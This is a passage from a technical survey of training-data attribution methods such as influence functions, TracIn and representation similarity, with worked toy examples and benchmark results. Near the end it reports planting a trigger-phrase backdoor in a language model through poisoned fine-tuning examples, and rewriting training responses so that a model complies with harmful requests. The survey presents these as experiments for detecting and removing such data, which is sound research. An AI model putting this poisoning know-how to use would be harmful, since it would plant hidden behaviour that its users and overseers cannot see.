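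If the final layer is linear, the same weights also reconstruct the model's output from its outputs for the reference examples. With C and R as the reference set, an input of 2.5 is half of C's input plus half of R's, and the toy model's prediction for it, 5, is half of its prediction for C, 4, plus half of its prediction for R, 6. The method doesn't use R's label of 9, because it explains the model's output by the model's other outputs.

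The residual is the distance between h and the best mixture. Q's input of 1 lies outside the range from 2 to 3, so the best mixture is C alone, with a residual of 1 and a prediction of 4 instead of 2. A large residual is a sign that the chosen examples can't account for the query, which a plain list of neighbours doesn't show.

Crabbé and colleagues tested SimplEx on a digit classifier and on a model that predicts deaths from prostate cancer. With 1,000 reference images or 100 reference patients, the mixtures reproduced both representations and outputs almost perfectly, and about five examples per query were enough. Averages of the nearest neighbours were less accurate, and adding more neighbours made them worse. However, different sets of mixture weights can sometimes fit a query equally well.

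Crabbé and colleagues then applied the cancer model, which had learned from American patients, to British patients, who were generally older and at earlier stages of the disease. With American reference patients, the residual identified the British patients in a mixed group of 200 more reliably than distances to neighbours did. In one case, the model misjudged a British patient. The American reference patients in the mixture all resembled this patient, and the model had classified them correctly. When the reference patients were British, the model had also misjudged the most heavily weighted one. That reference patient had no influence on the model, but the earlier error would have given a British doctor reason to doubt the prediction. They chose this case as an illustration and don't report how often such warnings are right.

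### How similarity did in tests

Two studies in 2021 compared similarity of representations with the gradient methods. Hanawa and colleagues used two image, two text and two tabular datasets, with 500 queries in each of ten repetitions. They first checked whether the top-ranked training example had the class the model predicted. In a second test, on subclasses, they merged a dataset's classes at random into two groups, trained a model to tell the groups apart, and checked whether the top example came from the query's original class. In a third, they compared the rankings from a trained model with those from a model with random parameters. A measure failed this test if the two rankings were strongly correlated on some datasets, because its rankings then hardly depended on what the model had learned.

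| Measure | Same class | Same subclass | Random-parameter test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of inputs | 66.9% | 62.1% | failed |
| Cosine, last layer | 88.8% | 63.6% | passed |
| Cosine, all layers | 87.1% | 73.8% | failed |
| Dot product, last layer | 57.9% | 28.4% | failed |
| Cosine of gradients | 99.6% | 75.3% | passed |

Cosine similarity between last-layer representations was much better than similarity between raw inputs at finding examples of the right class, but hardly better at finding examples of the right subclass. This makes sense if the last layer mainly keeps information useful for predicting the labels. The dot product did badly because a few examples with very long vectors ranked at the top for many queries. None of these tests involved removing training examples.

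Pezeshkpour and colleagues did remove examples when they compared gradient rankings with similarity rankings. They deleted the 500 top-ranked examples and retrained the model. The table shows the average fall in the probability of the original answer over 50 queries.

| Ranking | Film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between representations | 0.540 | 0.266 |
| Cosine of representations | 0.430 | 0.306 |
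| Representer points | 0.490 | 0.230 |
| Influence functions | 0.526 | 0.407 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.516 | 0.446 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.029 |

The similarity measures did about as well as influence functions on film reviews but worse on sentence pairs. With only 50 deletions, the order on sentence pairs reversed. Deleting the examples selected by the three similarity measures caused falls of 0.088 to 0.106, compared with 0.042 for influence functions, which did no better than random deletion (0.039). The influence functions covered only the last layer, so the result is weak evidence about better versions.

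They also tested whether the methods could reveal that a model relies on a misleading shortcut. A model that judges whether one sentence follows from another may learn to predict that it does whenever the two share many words. For queries where this shortcut had apparently misled the model, the average word overlap in the top-ranked training pair was 0.56 for distance and cosine, 0.43 for influence functions and 0.39 for similarity computed with a general-purpose sentence model, compared with 0.40 for random pairs. The useful information therefore came from the representations of the classifier itself, which had learned the shortcut.

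Gradient cosine and RelatIF, which correct for long gradients, scored 0.55 on the same test. But suppressing unusual examples can hide informative ones, as Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) found in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*. They define class outliers as ambiguous training examples with a high loss. On photographs of dogs and fish, influence functions, datamodels and TracIn repeatedly listed such images, whatever the query, while RelatIF avoided most of them. The researchers then planted rules in a set of text messages, such as labelling all French messages as spam, and explained queries to which a rule applied. In lists of ten examples, the same rule applied to 82% of the examples from influence functions and 79% of those from datamodels, but 30% of those from RelatIF. RelatIF had ranked the messages that revealed the rule lower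 because they had a high loss.

*AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024) combines influence with similarity of representations, which Nematov and colleagues had not tested in their earlier work. It keeps outliers only if they are close to the query, and sorts examples by whether they support or oppose the prediction and whether they share its label. For a prediction that looks correct, it shows supporting examples with both labels, so that the user can see the model's decision boundary. For a wrong prediction, it shows all four groups.

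### Examples in a prompt

A language model can also learn a task from labelled examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. These are reference examples because the model's parameters stay fixed, but they can directly change its answer. Their effect is easy to measure by running the model on prompts with different random subsets of the examples, then comparing the runs with and without a given example. This is still a randomized experiment, but it needs no retraining, and there is no noise between training runs because every prompt is given to the same model.

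Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, applied this to nine language tasks and seven models with 6 to 30 billion parameters. For each task, they filled prompts with up to 52 examples chosen at random from 400 labelled ones, measured accuracy on 200 validation questions, and scored each example by the difference of means. They then built prompts from the top-scoring examples and tested them on new questions.

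The study compared seven ways of choosing examples by their average rank across all models and tasks, where 1 is best and 7 is worst. The difference of means averaged 2.96 and a linear datamodel 2.98. Similarity averaged 4.33, hardly better than random choice at 4.37. However, the study used similarity to choose one fixed set of examples close to the validation questions, so the result doesn't show how well similarity works when each query gets its own neighbours.

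Prompts built from the top fifth of examples beat prompts built from the bottom fifth by 16.3 percentage points with LLaMA-13B on a set of science questions, the largest gap among 36 combinations of model and task. In six combinations, the top fifth did worse, by as much as 8.4 points.

Scores for single examples are less reliable than these group comparisons. An average example appeared in at least 30 prompts. If accuracy varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 5 points, an average over 30 prompts has a standard error of about 0.9 points. That is larger than the effects of three examples that Nguyen and Wong single out as harmful, one of them mislabelled, which have scores between −0.2 and −0.7 points. The scores also depend on the model. For any task, the seven models had at most four of their most helpful or most harmful examples in common.

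Chang and Jia (2022), in *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning*, used shorter prompts of three or four examples. One of their methods, CondAcc, scores an example by the average accuracy of the prompts that contain it, which gives the same ranking as the difference of means if all examples appear equally often. Drawing random prompts from the 20 highest-scoring of 1,000 examples raised average accuracy by 7.7 percentage points over five tasks and two models. Choosing the examples that worked best as the only example in a prompt helped much less.

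Chang and Jia paired every input with every possible label, right or wrong, and used CondAcc to select among the pairs. With the model GPT-J, prompts made from the selected pairs reached an average accuracy of 71.3%, compared with 65.2% for random prompts with correct labels, even though some of the selected labels were wrong. A high score for an example is therefore not evidence that its label is right. Correct labels do help on average, since random prompts from the full set of right and wrong pairs reached only 61.8%.

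Examples in a prompt have a fixed order, unlike those in a training set, so Chang and Jia's second method, a datamodel, gives each example a separate weight at each position. Each datamodel predicts the margin on one validation question, so its weights explain the answer to that question. To score an example overall, they count its positive weights across positions and questions. Selecting examples by this score raised accuracy by 6.3 points on average, a smaller gain than with CondAcc, which ignores position.

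Nguyen and Wong measured the effect of order. They divided 100 examples into four groups for prompts of four examples, tried all 24 possible orders with the model OPT-6.7B, and scored every example at every position. The size of the effects grew steadily towards the end of the prompt and was about 2 percentage points larger in the last position than in the first. A score averaged over positions can hide this. For instance, an example that raises accuracy by 3 points in the last position and lowers it by 1 in each of the other three would score zero. The position of the whole block of examples may also matter. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) compares placing the block at the start or end of either the system instructions or the user's message.

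Later work has found other effects that a single score can hide. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) found that, in prompts with one example, the example's label alone changed how well most models judged whether one sentence follows from another. Examples labelled "entailment" usually worked best. An example may therefore score well because of its label, regardless of its content, unless the comparison holds the mix of labels fixed, as Nguyen and Wong's prompts did. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports that correctly labelled examples can hurt performance when their inputs differ in kind from the query. It argues that the model infers the task from the whole set of examples. If so, adding up separate scores misses part of the effect.

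*Similar Is Not Useful* (2026) applies the method beyond text, to a robot controller that looks up recorded demonstrations while it acts. The researchers gave it 60 random sets of five demonstrations, ran ten trials with each set, and estimated each demonstration's effect by regressing the success rate on which ones were present. They compared the five demonstrations with the highest estimated effects to the five that looked most like the robot's starting view. If the sets came from 20 demonstrations, each appeared in about 15 sets, or 150 trials, so the standard error of its estimated effect would be up to about 5 percentage points.

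## What the scores do and do not estimate

Two attribution methods can rank the same examples differently without either of them being wrong. Li and colleagues separate this kind of disagreement from approximation error. They define the influence of example k on a query q as

average of [B(q; counterfactual model) − B(q; trained model)]

where B is the output function and the average covers any randomness in training. The value depends on three choices: the output, the change to example k, and the training process that turns this change into a new model. In the toy data, C ranks last if the change is a deletion and first if it is a small change of label. Approximation error is the distance between a method's score and the true value for one fixed set of choices. If two methods make different choices, they have different targets, and comparing their rankings can't show which is more accurate.

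Even similarity of representations fits the definition. Li and colleagues show that the dot product of the representations of the query and example k is proportional to the change in the query's output after one gradient step on an invented loss. That step raises the output for example k whatever its label. In the toy model, such a step on C raises the slope, although real training on C would leave it at 2. The proportionality is exact, but the invented training has little to do with how the model learned.

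### Exact rankings that disagree

Li and colleagues trained logistic regression on 20,000 clothing images. The training loss has a single minimum, which they located almost exactly, so they could calculate most of the effects directly. For each of 1,000 queries they ranked 1,000 training images, varying one of the three choices at a time. They compared rankings by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A τ of 0.408 means that the two rankings agree on the order of about 70% of pairs.

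| Choice varied | Rankings compared | Kendall's τ | Overlap in top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | loss and soft margin | 1.000 | 100% |
| Output | loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 93% |
| Output | loss and logit | 0.408 | 79% |
| Change | removal and tiny extra weight | 0.980 | 94% |
| Change | removal and large extra weight | 0.771 | 59% |
| Training | one step and five steps | 0.957 | 91% |
| Training | one step and influence function | 0.043 | 38% |

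The hard margin is the label's logit minus the highest other logit. The soft margin is a smoothed version that rises exactly when the loss falls, so it must give the same ranking as the loss.

If the training loss is an average over the 20,000 images, the tiny extra weight equals a fifth of a copy of the image and the large one equals 2,000 copies. Even so, most pairs keep their order. Changing the output also alters the top of the list less than the ranking as a whole. In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, changing the output or the training had similar effects. But removing an image and giving it extra weight produced almost unrelated rankings, possibly because the network had no single minimum to return to.

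### Wrong labels and the choice of output

Li and colleagues then tested whether the choice of output matters in practice. They trained ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images after corrupting 20% of the labels at random. A separate set of 5,000 images had trusted labels. Each method ranked the training images by their estimated harm to performance on the trusted set. A good ranking should put the mislabeled images first.

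The study measures this with AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of images checked so far that have wrong labels, and recall is the share of all wrong labels found so far. AUPRC is roughly the average of the precision at each point where a wrong label turns up. For example, if two of five labels are wrong and they rank first and third, the precisions are 1 and 2/3, which average 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of wrong labels, which is 0.2 in the study.

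| Method | Loss as output | Logit | Hard margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| Influence functions (LiSSA) | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

Similarity of representations scored 0.216, close to the 0.198 for random order, as expected for a method that does not use the labels being inspected. Weighting the similarities by how each training label affects the loss, as representer points do, raised the score to 0.337.

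Replacing the loss with a logit helped TracIn a great deal and hurt LiSSA. TracIn may have gained because the logit removes the factor 1 − p. This factor multiplies every score equally for a single query, but in a total over 5,000 trusted images it gives most of the weight to those the model gets wrong. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same change lowered LiSSA's score. LiSSA got worse only in the lower part of its list. In its top 1%, 99.5% of the examples had wrong labels with the logit, compared with 96.4% with the loss.

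Removing the top 10% of TracIn's list and retraining raised test accuracy by 3.20 percentage points when TracIn measured influence on the logit and by 1.06 points when it measured influence on the loss. Removing images by similarity lowered accuracy. These tests measure usefulness, so they don't show that influence on a logit is more correct than influence on a loss.

The best output to use also depends on the type of fault being sought. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-8B on 5,000 science questions, 500 with wrong answers and a different 500 with explanations that belonged to other questions. Outputs based on the answer found the wrong answers with an AUPRC of 0.64 to 0.94, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 for the loss on the explanation. The explanation loss was better at finding the mismatched explanations. With the gradient dot product, it scored 0.596, compared with 0.242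 for the answer margin.

### Networks without a single minimum

The influence formula assumes that training has reached the loss's only minimum, but a deep network's loss has more than one. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how much this matters. They started with networks trained to classify iris flowers, which were small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. With one hidden layer of five units, predicted and measured effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 when training included weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. The correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as network width increased from 8 to 50 units, and it also fell considerably at a depth of eight layers.

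The correlation was mostly lower for larger networks. On MNIST, for the test image with the highest loss, it was 0.87 for a small convolutional network and 0.22 for ResNet-50. The results were less consistent on CIFAR-10, where leaving out weight decay raised the correlation for ResNet-18 from 0.42 to 0.69. Each figure comes from one test image and 40 training images, so some of the differences may be noise.

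On ImageNet, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15, but the measured effects were unreliable. Basu and colleagues measured each effect by removing one training image and continuing to train the finished model. When they continued training for the same time without removing any images, the loss on one test image changed by 0.679. A change of that size could easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million.

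Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the gap between influence functions and retraining to five sources:

1. **Warm start.** Influence functions describe a movement away from the trained parameters. Retraining from scratch may end at a different minimum.
2. **Proximity.** Damping acts as a penalty on moving far from the trained parameters, and retraining has no such penalty.
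3. **Non-convergence.** If training stopped early, retraining to convergence also includes the effect of training for longer.
4. **Linearization.** The formula extrapolates along a straight line.
5. **Solver error.** Methods such as LiSSA only approximate the inverse Hessian.

Only the last two are errors in the usual sense. The first three change the quantity being estimated, and they accounted for most of the gap in the study's neural networks, which included classifiers, regression models and a small language model.

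The toy model shows how non-convergence can mislead. After one training step, the slope is 1.2 and Q's loss is 1.62. If we then delete B and train to convergence, the slope reaches 1.8 and Q's loss falls to 0.72. B appears harmful, but the loss fell only because the model trained for longer.

Bae, Ng and colleagues remove this effect with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θₛ be the parameters where training stopped. Up to a constant factor, the PBRF is the θ that minimizes

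(sum over training examples of D) − (loss on m) + (λ/2) × squared distance from θₛ

D measures how far the model's prediction for an example has moved from its prediction at θₛ. For squared error and the usual classification loss, using D has the same effect as replacing every label with the model's own prediction. In the toy model, the labels of A, B and C become 1.2, 1.2 and 2.4, which a slope of 1.2 already fits perfectly. Without damping, subtracting B's real loss moves the slope to 0.84 and raises Q's loss by 0.71. The influence function at 1.2 predicts a rise of 0.54, so B is now helpful by both measures.

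The next table gives the Spearman correlation between influence estimates on MNIST and three kinds of measured effect.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Training on from the final model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae, Ng and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate a different quantity, the PBRF, and are not inherently fragile. The last column supports this conclusion. However, the PBRF includes the damping and starting point of the influence calculation, so some of the agreement comes from defining the target to be closer to what the method computes. The first column is also weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because it covers only 20 randomly chosen deletions per network, and noise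 between runs can make accurate scores look inaccurate in such tests.

The right target depends on the use. The study also shows that the PBRF is good enough for finding mislabelled examples. But a hospital that plans to delete some records and retrain its model needs to know how retraining without them would change the model.

### Random training

Noise between training runs limits the linear datamodeling score (LDS), and researchers usually average this noise away. Mlodozeniec and colleagues treat it as part of what the data determines. The effect of removing an example may appear in the mean of the output, in its variance, or in the Wasserstein distance between the outputs of runs with and without the example. When the output is a single number, this distance can be calculated by sorting the outputs within each set of runs, pairing them in order, and taking the square root of the average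 squared difference.

Suppose four runs with an example all predict 2, while four runs without it predict 1, 1, 3 and 3. The mean is 2 in both cases, so the example has no average effect, but removing it raises the variance from 0 to 1, and the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of predictions is 1. In their small regression task, removing the point with the largest Wasserstein distance moved the mean only modestly but made the predictions much more uncertain. A different point had the largest effect on the mean. They also used the method to find MNIST images that changed the variance of an output a lot and its mean little, and retraining confirmed these predicted changes.

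Mlodozeniec and colleagues estimate such changes without retraining by applying unrolling to each of several training runs. Each run gives a prediction of the output without the example, and these predictions form a distribution. They also prove, under certain assumptions, that influence functions are a limit of unrolling over long training, even if the loss is not convex. This is a second reply to the objection about minima, and it justifies influence functions as descriptions of many possible runs.

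*f-INE* shows that influence functions, TracIn and TRAK give inconsistent scores when the training data arrives in a different order. It proposes defining influence by comparing the distribution of gradient dot products for the full training set with the distribution for the set without the example. Someone interested in a single model can instead fix the randomness in training, as MAGIC does. Yu and colleagues warn that, because retrained models are noisy, a method that agrees with them more closely does not necessarily retrieve better examples.

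### When only the final model is available

Many people who want to explain a prediction have downloaded a model that somebody else trained. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this case from two others, in which the investigator can rerun the training or has saved checkpoints. An investigator who has the training algorithm can ask how much an example contributed to the model. Because training can't be retraced from the final model alone, Wei and colleagues ask instead how sensitive that model is to the example.

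Their standard for this is further training. Starting from the final parameters, they train one copy on the whole training set and another on the set without the example. The score is

average of [output after further training without the example − output after further training with everything]

where the average covers random choices such as the order of the data. The second term removes the effect of extra training that made B look harmful. From a slope of 1.2, one more step of size 0.1 takes the toy model to 1.68 with all three points and 1.50 without B. Q's loss falls to 0.87 in the first case and 1.13 in the second, so B helps by about 0.25.

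Wei and colleagues show that several gradient methods approximate this standard. A first-order approximation of the loss gives the dot product of gradients, and a second-order one gives influence functions. For a model that has not converged, their derivation corrects the training gradient by adding the example's own Hessian times the parameter change that further training on all the examples would cause. In the toy model at 1.2, the usual formula predicts that deleting B changes the slope by −0.3. With the correction, the predicted change is −0.167, the same as at the minimum. The true difference after training to convergence is −0.2.

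Dot products sometimes matched a short period of further training well on tables, images and text, but the match weakened as training continued. Influence functions were more stable but, surprisingly, never matched further training as well as dot products did at their best.

Sensitivity and past contribution can differ, as they do for C, which matters early in the toy model's training but not at its end.

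### Groups

Most methods score a group by adding up its members' scores, which greatly underestimates the effect of removing both A and C from the toy data. Basu and colleagues cite *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) as evidence that influence functions stay accurate for groups when the loss is convex. But Rubinstein and Hopkins found that influence functions typically underestimate group effects even in logistic regression, so they may rank groups more accurately than they estimate the size of the effects. In neural networks, Bae, Ng and colleagues found that linearization error rose sharply as they removed more examples.

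Adding up scores also wastes places on near-duplicates. If the ten highest-scoring images are ten copies of one photograph, a top-ten list holds one piece of information. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* scores the whole group at once, by how much more uncertain the prediction becomes without it. If the prediction has a normal distribution, the information lost is

½ ln(variance without the group / variance with it)

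In the toy model, the variance of the slope is 1 divided by the sum of x² over the points present, and the prediction for Q has the same variance because Q's x is 1.

| Group removed | Variance | Information lost | Sum of single scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/5 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B | 1/5 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| C | 1 / 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| A and B | 1/4 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.90 | 0.64 |

A and C score higher together than apart. But A and B get the same score, because the score does not depend on labels in this setting. It therefore identifies data that determines the prediction, whether or not that data supports the query's label.

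Checking every group is impractical, so the method builds one step by step. It picks the best example, subtracts the part of the query that example explains, and searches again with the remainder. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0.8), and the training gradients are (1, 0), (1, 0), and (0, 0.9). Ranking by dot product puts the two identical examples first. With little noise in the data, the step-by-step method picks one of them, is left with (0, 0.8), and then picks the third example. The practical version uses a related quantity, the uncertainty removed by training on the group alone.

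In removal tests on clothing images, removing the examples chosen by the information scores caused more misclassifications than removing those chosen by the other methods. On CIFAR-10 the information scores did only slightly better than TRAK, and on a text task EK-FAC influence functions did best when few examples were removed. The information scores had a clearer advantage in choosing a small training set. With 500 CIFAR-10 images, the step-by-step choice gave an accuracy of 35.3%, compared with 30.8% for random choice, 23.2% for EK-FAC and 15.7% for TRAK. EK-FAC and TRAK picked too many images from some classes, which explained much of their shortfall. Balancing the classes helped them a lot but did not eliminate it.

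### Which correlations support a causal claim

Several of the methods start from a correlation, and only some correlations say anything about cause and effect.

| What varies together | Causal reading |
|---|---|
| An example's presence in randomly drawn training sets and the query's output | Yes, as an average effect for sets of that size |
| An example's presence in datasets that people assembled and the query's output | No, unless nothing else relevant differs |
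| Two losses across models with probabilities proportional to exp(−F) | Yes, for a slight change of weight and an average over those models |
| Two losses across an arbitrary collection of models | No |
| Two representations in one model | No |
| A method's summed scores and the outputs of retrained models | Supports predictions about similar removals, but not each single score |

We can interpret correlation with an example's presence causally because the training examples are drawn at random, and covariance between losses because of the reweighting identity. If the models don't come from the distribution in that identity, their losses on two examples can be correlated for any shared reason. For example, if a small, a medium and a large language model have losses of 3, 2 and 1 on a chemistry question and 6, 4 and 2 on a French poem, the losses are perfectly correlated, but only because of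 the models' sizes.

Even within the right distribution, the identity applies to covariance rather than correlation. Correlation divides covariance by the spread of each loss, which keeps the sign but can change how the examples rank. Covariance is also symmetric, so it can't show which of two examples affected the model's prediction on the other.

Removing a group of examples and retraining can show whether that group caused a behaviour. Li and colleagues taught Qwen3-8B to give a wrong answer when a trigger phrase appeared in a certain context, using 500 poisoned examples among 5,000. The trigger worked 80.9% of the time. After they removed the 10% of examples that TracIn ranked highest, with the answer's logit as the output, and retrained, it worked 5.3% of the time. Removing the 500 poisoned examples instead gave 5.0%. This confirms that the selected group caused the behaviour, but not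 that any single example's score is correct.

### Deleting or rewriting influential examples

Such a clean result needs a behaviour that comes from a few examples. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, studied a more diffuse behaviour, a language model's tendency to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC influence functions to rank the fine-tuning data of four models with roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters, and took 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking. They either deleted those examples, doubled their weight, or rewrote the responses while keeping the instructions. They then retrained the models with the data in the same order.

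Influence scores should predict the effects of deleting or doubling examples. When Luo and colleagues made these changes, the effects were unstable and sometimes went in the wrong direction, and trying other weights did not help. Rewriting the examples' responses had far more consistent effects. Rewriting them to decline made the models decline more often, rewriting them to answer had the opposite effect, and both effects were much larger than those of rewriting random examples.

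Deleting the toy point C does not move the line, but changing its label moves the line more than changing any other label. An example can therefore be redundant with its current label and still have a large effect if that label changes. So an influence ranking that fails to predict the effect of deletion may still find relevant examples.

It is less certain how much the ranking adds. Luo and colleagues also picked examples by how strongly the model internally represented them as unanswerable. Rewriting these examples to answer the question worked about as well as rewriting those picked by influence scores, although influence scores did better in the other direction. A second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, also had mixed results. The table gives scores for OLMo2-7B on two safety tests, where higher is better. The selected examples are those that should support refusal.

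| Intervention | WJB-Harmful, selected | WJB-Harmful, random | HarmBench, selected | HarmBench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.793 | 0.816 | 0.853 |
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.763 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite to refuse | 0.880 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite to comply | 0.334 | 0.346 | 0.416 | 0.631 |

Doubling the weight of the selected examples should have raised both scores, but it lowered them slightly. Rewriting their responses to comply had a huge effect, but on the first test, doing the same to random examples did almost as much damage, so the new responses mattered more than which examples were selected. Rewriting the responses to refuse also made the model turn down more harmless requests.

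### The training recipe

Whether scores predict the results of retraining also depends on the training recipe. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues varied the recipe for short stretches of training in a model with 86 million parameters. They computed MAGIC scores for each stretch, then removed 1% of the text blocks and retrained from the same checkpoint.

| Training steps | Blocks per step | LDS |
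|---|---|---|
| 25 | 512 | 0.90 to 0.99 |
| 100 | 128 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 256 | 0.57 to 0.94 |
| 200 | 256 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 256 | −0.08 |

The same method ranges from nearly perfect to useless across the rows. It did worse on longer stretches when the batch size was fixed. The benefit of large batches is harder to judge because the stretches with 512 blocks per step were also the shortest.

The scores also depended on a constant in the optimizer. AdamW divides each update by a square root, and MAGIC needs a small constant inside that root to keep the derivative finite. Without the constant, the scores were too large for the computer to represent. With a constant of 0.000001, the LDS was 0.96. In full training runs, constants of 0.0001 and above stopped the model from learning the arithmetic, so there was no learned skill to attribute to the training examples.

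As a baseline, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues ranked the blocks by the dot product of gradients at the start of each stretch. The rankings looked sensible, with arithmetic among the most helpful blocks and web text among the most harmful, but their linear datamodeling scores (LDS) were between −0.08 and 0.21.

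## Tests in which the responsible examples are known

Researchers can reduce the computation and noise involved in retraining tests by using cases where they already know which examples are responsible. They plant examples that must be responsible for some behaviour, or isolate the training text that could have produced it, and then check whether the attribution method ranks those examples first.

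In these tests, researchers usually measure precision or recall among the k highest-ranked examples. If a researcher plants 20 examples and a method puts four of them in its top ten, its precision is 40% (four of ten) and its recall is 20% (four of 20). A perfect method would have a recall of 50%, because the top ten can hold only half of the planted examples. When k equals the number of responsible examples, precision and recall are the same.

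### Flipped labels and planted unsafe text

In the simplest test, researchers flip the labels of some training examples at random and check whether the method ranks the flipped ones first. Koh and Liang did this with spam emails, and Pruthi and colleagues did it with CIFAR-10 photographs. The test needs only one trained model, and it matches a real use of these methods, which is finding wrong labels.

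However, finding wrong labels doesn't involve any particular prediction, because researchers score each example against itself or add up its scores over many trusted examples. In the three-point data, suppose A's label is wrong. Each point's influence on itself is 1/6 for A, 1/6 for B and 0 for C, so A and B look equally suspect, although A harms the prediction for the query and B helps it. A method can therefore be good at finding wrong labels without showing which of them affected a given prediction.

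Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) used a similar design for language models in *DATE-LM*. They mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations, fine-tuned models on the mixture, and ranked the training examples by their attribution scores for other unsafe examples. In a harder version, the harmless conversations also included safe replies to unsafe requests, such as refusals. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, with Llama-3.1-8B as the fine-tuned model.

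| Method | Ordinary harmless data | With safe look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Representation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.371 | 0.234 |

WildGuard, a separate model that recognises harmful text without using the fine-tuned model, did best once the look-alikes were present. The other methods misclassified many of the refusals as unsafe examples. A classifier can find the planted examples from their text alone, so doing well on this test isn't evidence that a method has traced the model's behaviour. Removing the 30 examples ranked highest by LESS, another method based on gradient cosines, did make retrained models safer.

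### Fact tracing and word search

Fact tracing means identifying the training passages from which a language model learned a particular fact. Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues introduced the first quantitative benchmark for it in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022). Until then, attribution methods were mainly used to clean data. They fine-tuned the language model mT5 on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts, with a name blanked out for the model to fill in. Existing annotations listed the facts stated in each sentence. The queries were facts that the model got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards, and the correct answers for each query were the sentences annotated with that fact.

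The baseline was BM25, a standard text-search score that adds up the words a query and a passage share, giving rare words more weight, without using the model. BM25 had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.78, where 1 means that a correct sentence always comes first. Representation similarity reached 0.64, TracIn 0.62 and the two combined 0.68. These figures overstate how well the attribution methods perform, because they ranked only a small set of candidates that always included the correct sentences.

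Akyürek and colleagues then built a second dataset of facts about 5,000 invented entities. Each entity had four written forms, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and the relations between entities had several wordings. This time TracIn's mean reciprocal rank was 1.00 and BM25's was 0.88. Among the top ten, TracIn's precision was 99.5% and BM25's was 52%. TracIn's recall was only 8%, because far more than ten sentences stated each fact.

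Two things had changed between the datasets. Queries and correct sentences shared fewer words, which hurt BM25, and the model could not have learned any of the facts beforehand, which helped TracIn. mT5's original training had included Wikipedia. If a model already predicts a fact well when fine-tuning begins, the gradients for that fact stay close to zero throughout, so TracIn has little to add up. Akyürek and colleagues call this saturation.

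Later benchmarks also gave conflicting results. Yu and colleagues point out that BM25 beat gradient methods in the tests by Chang and colleagues, who developed TrackStar, but lost to them in DATE-LM. For DATE-LM, Jiao and colleagues deliberately broke the overlap in wording by replacing names in the supporting passages with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that the model learned a false fact. The table shows recall among the top 50 passages.

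| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| Representation similarity | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.465 | 0.226 |

In earlier set-ups without swapped names, BM25 and representation similarity often did better than the attribution methods. Swapping the names put only some gradient methods ahead. With the larger model, the dot product of gradients did worse than BM25, and their cosine did no better than representation similarity.

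BM25 wins when the passages in the answer key repeat the query's words, as passages that state a fact usually do. Because BM25 doesn't use the model, it would return the same list for a model that had never trained on those passages. A gradient method that loses to BM25 may be poor at finding the passages the model learned the fact from, or it may be finding influential passages that the answer key leaves out.

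### Fictitious facts, repetition and distractors

Existing benchmarks differ in data, queries and tasks all at once, so comparing them can't show why a method fails. Yu and colleagues built CATT, a benchmark that let them vary one property of the dataset at a time.

One of its tasks teaches a model invented constant functions, such as f2, which returns v2 for every number. The names and values are new symbols that Yu and colleagues added to the model's vocabulary. The other task teaches arbitrary sorting rules, such as sending luggage with a red strap to the Birch queue and all other luggage to the Cedar queue. Training documents present each fact in different ways, and the queries use wording that appears in none of them. The researchers fine-tuned the language model Qwen3.5-4B three times on each version of the data. The main tests used 50 facts, with up to 50 documents for each. The researchers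 measured recall among the top N documents, where N is the number of documents that teach the fact. A random ranking would score about 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors.

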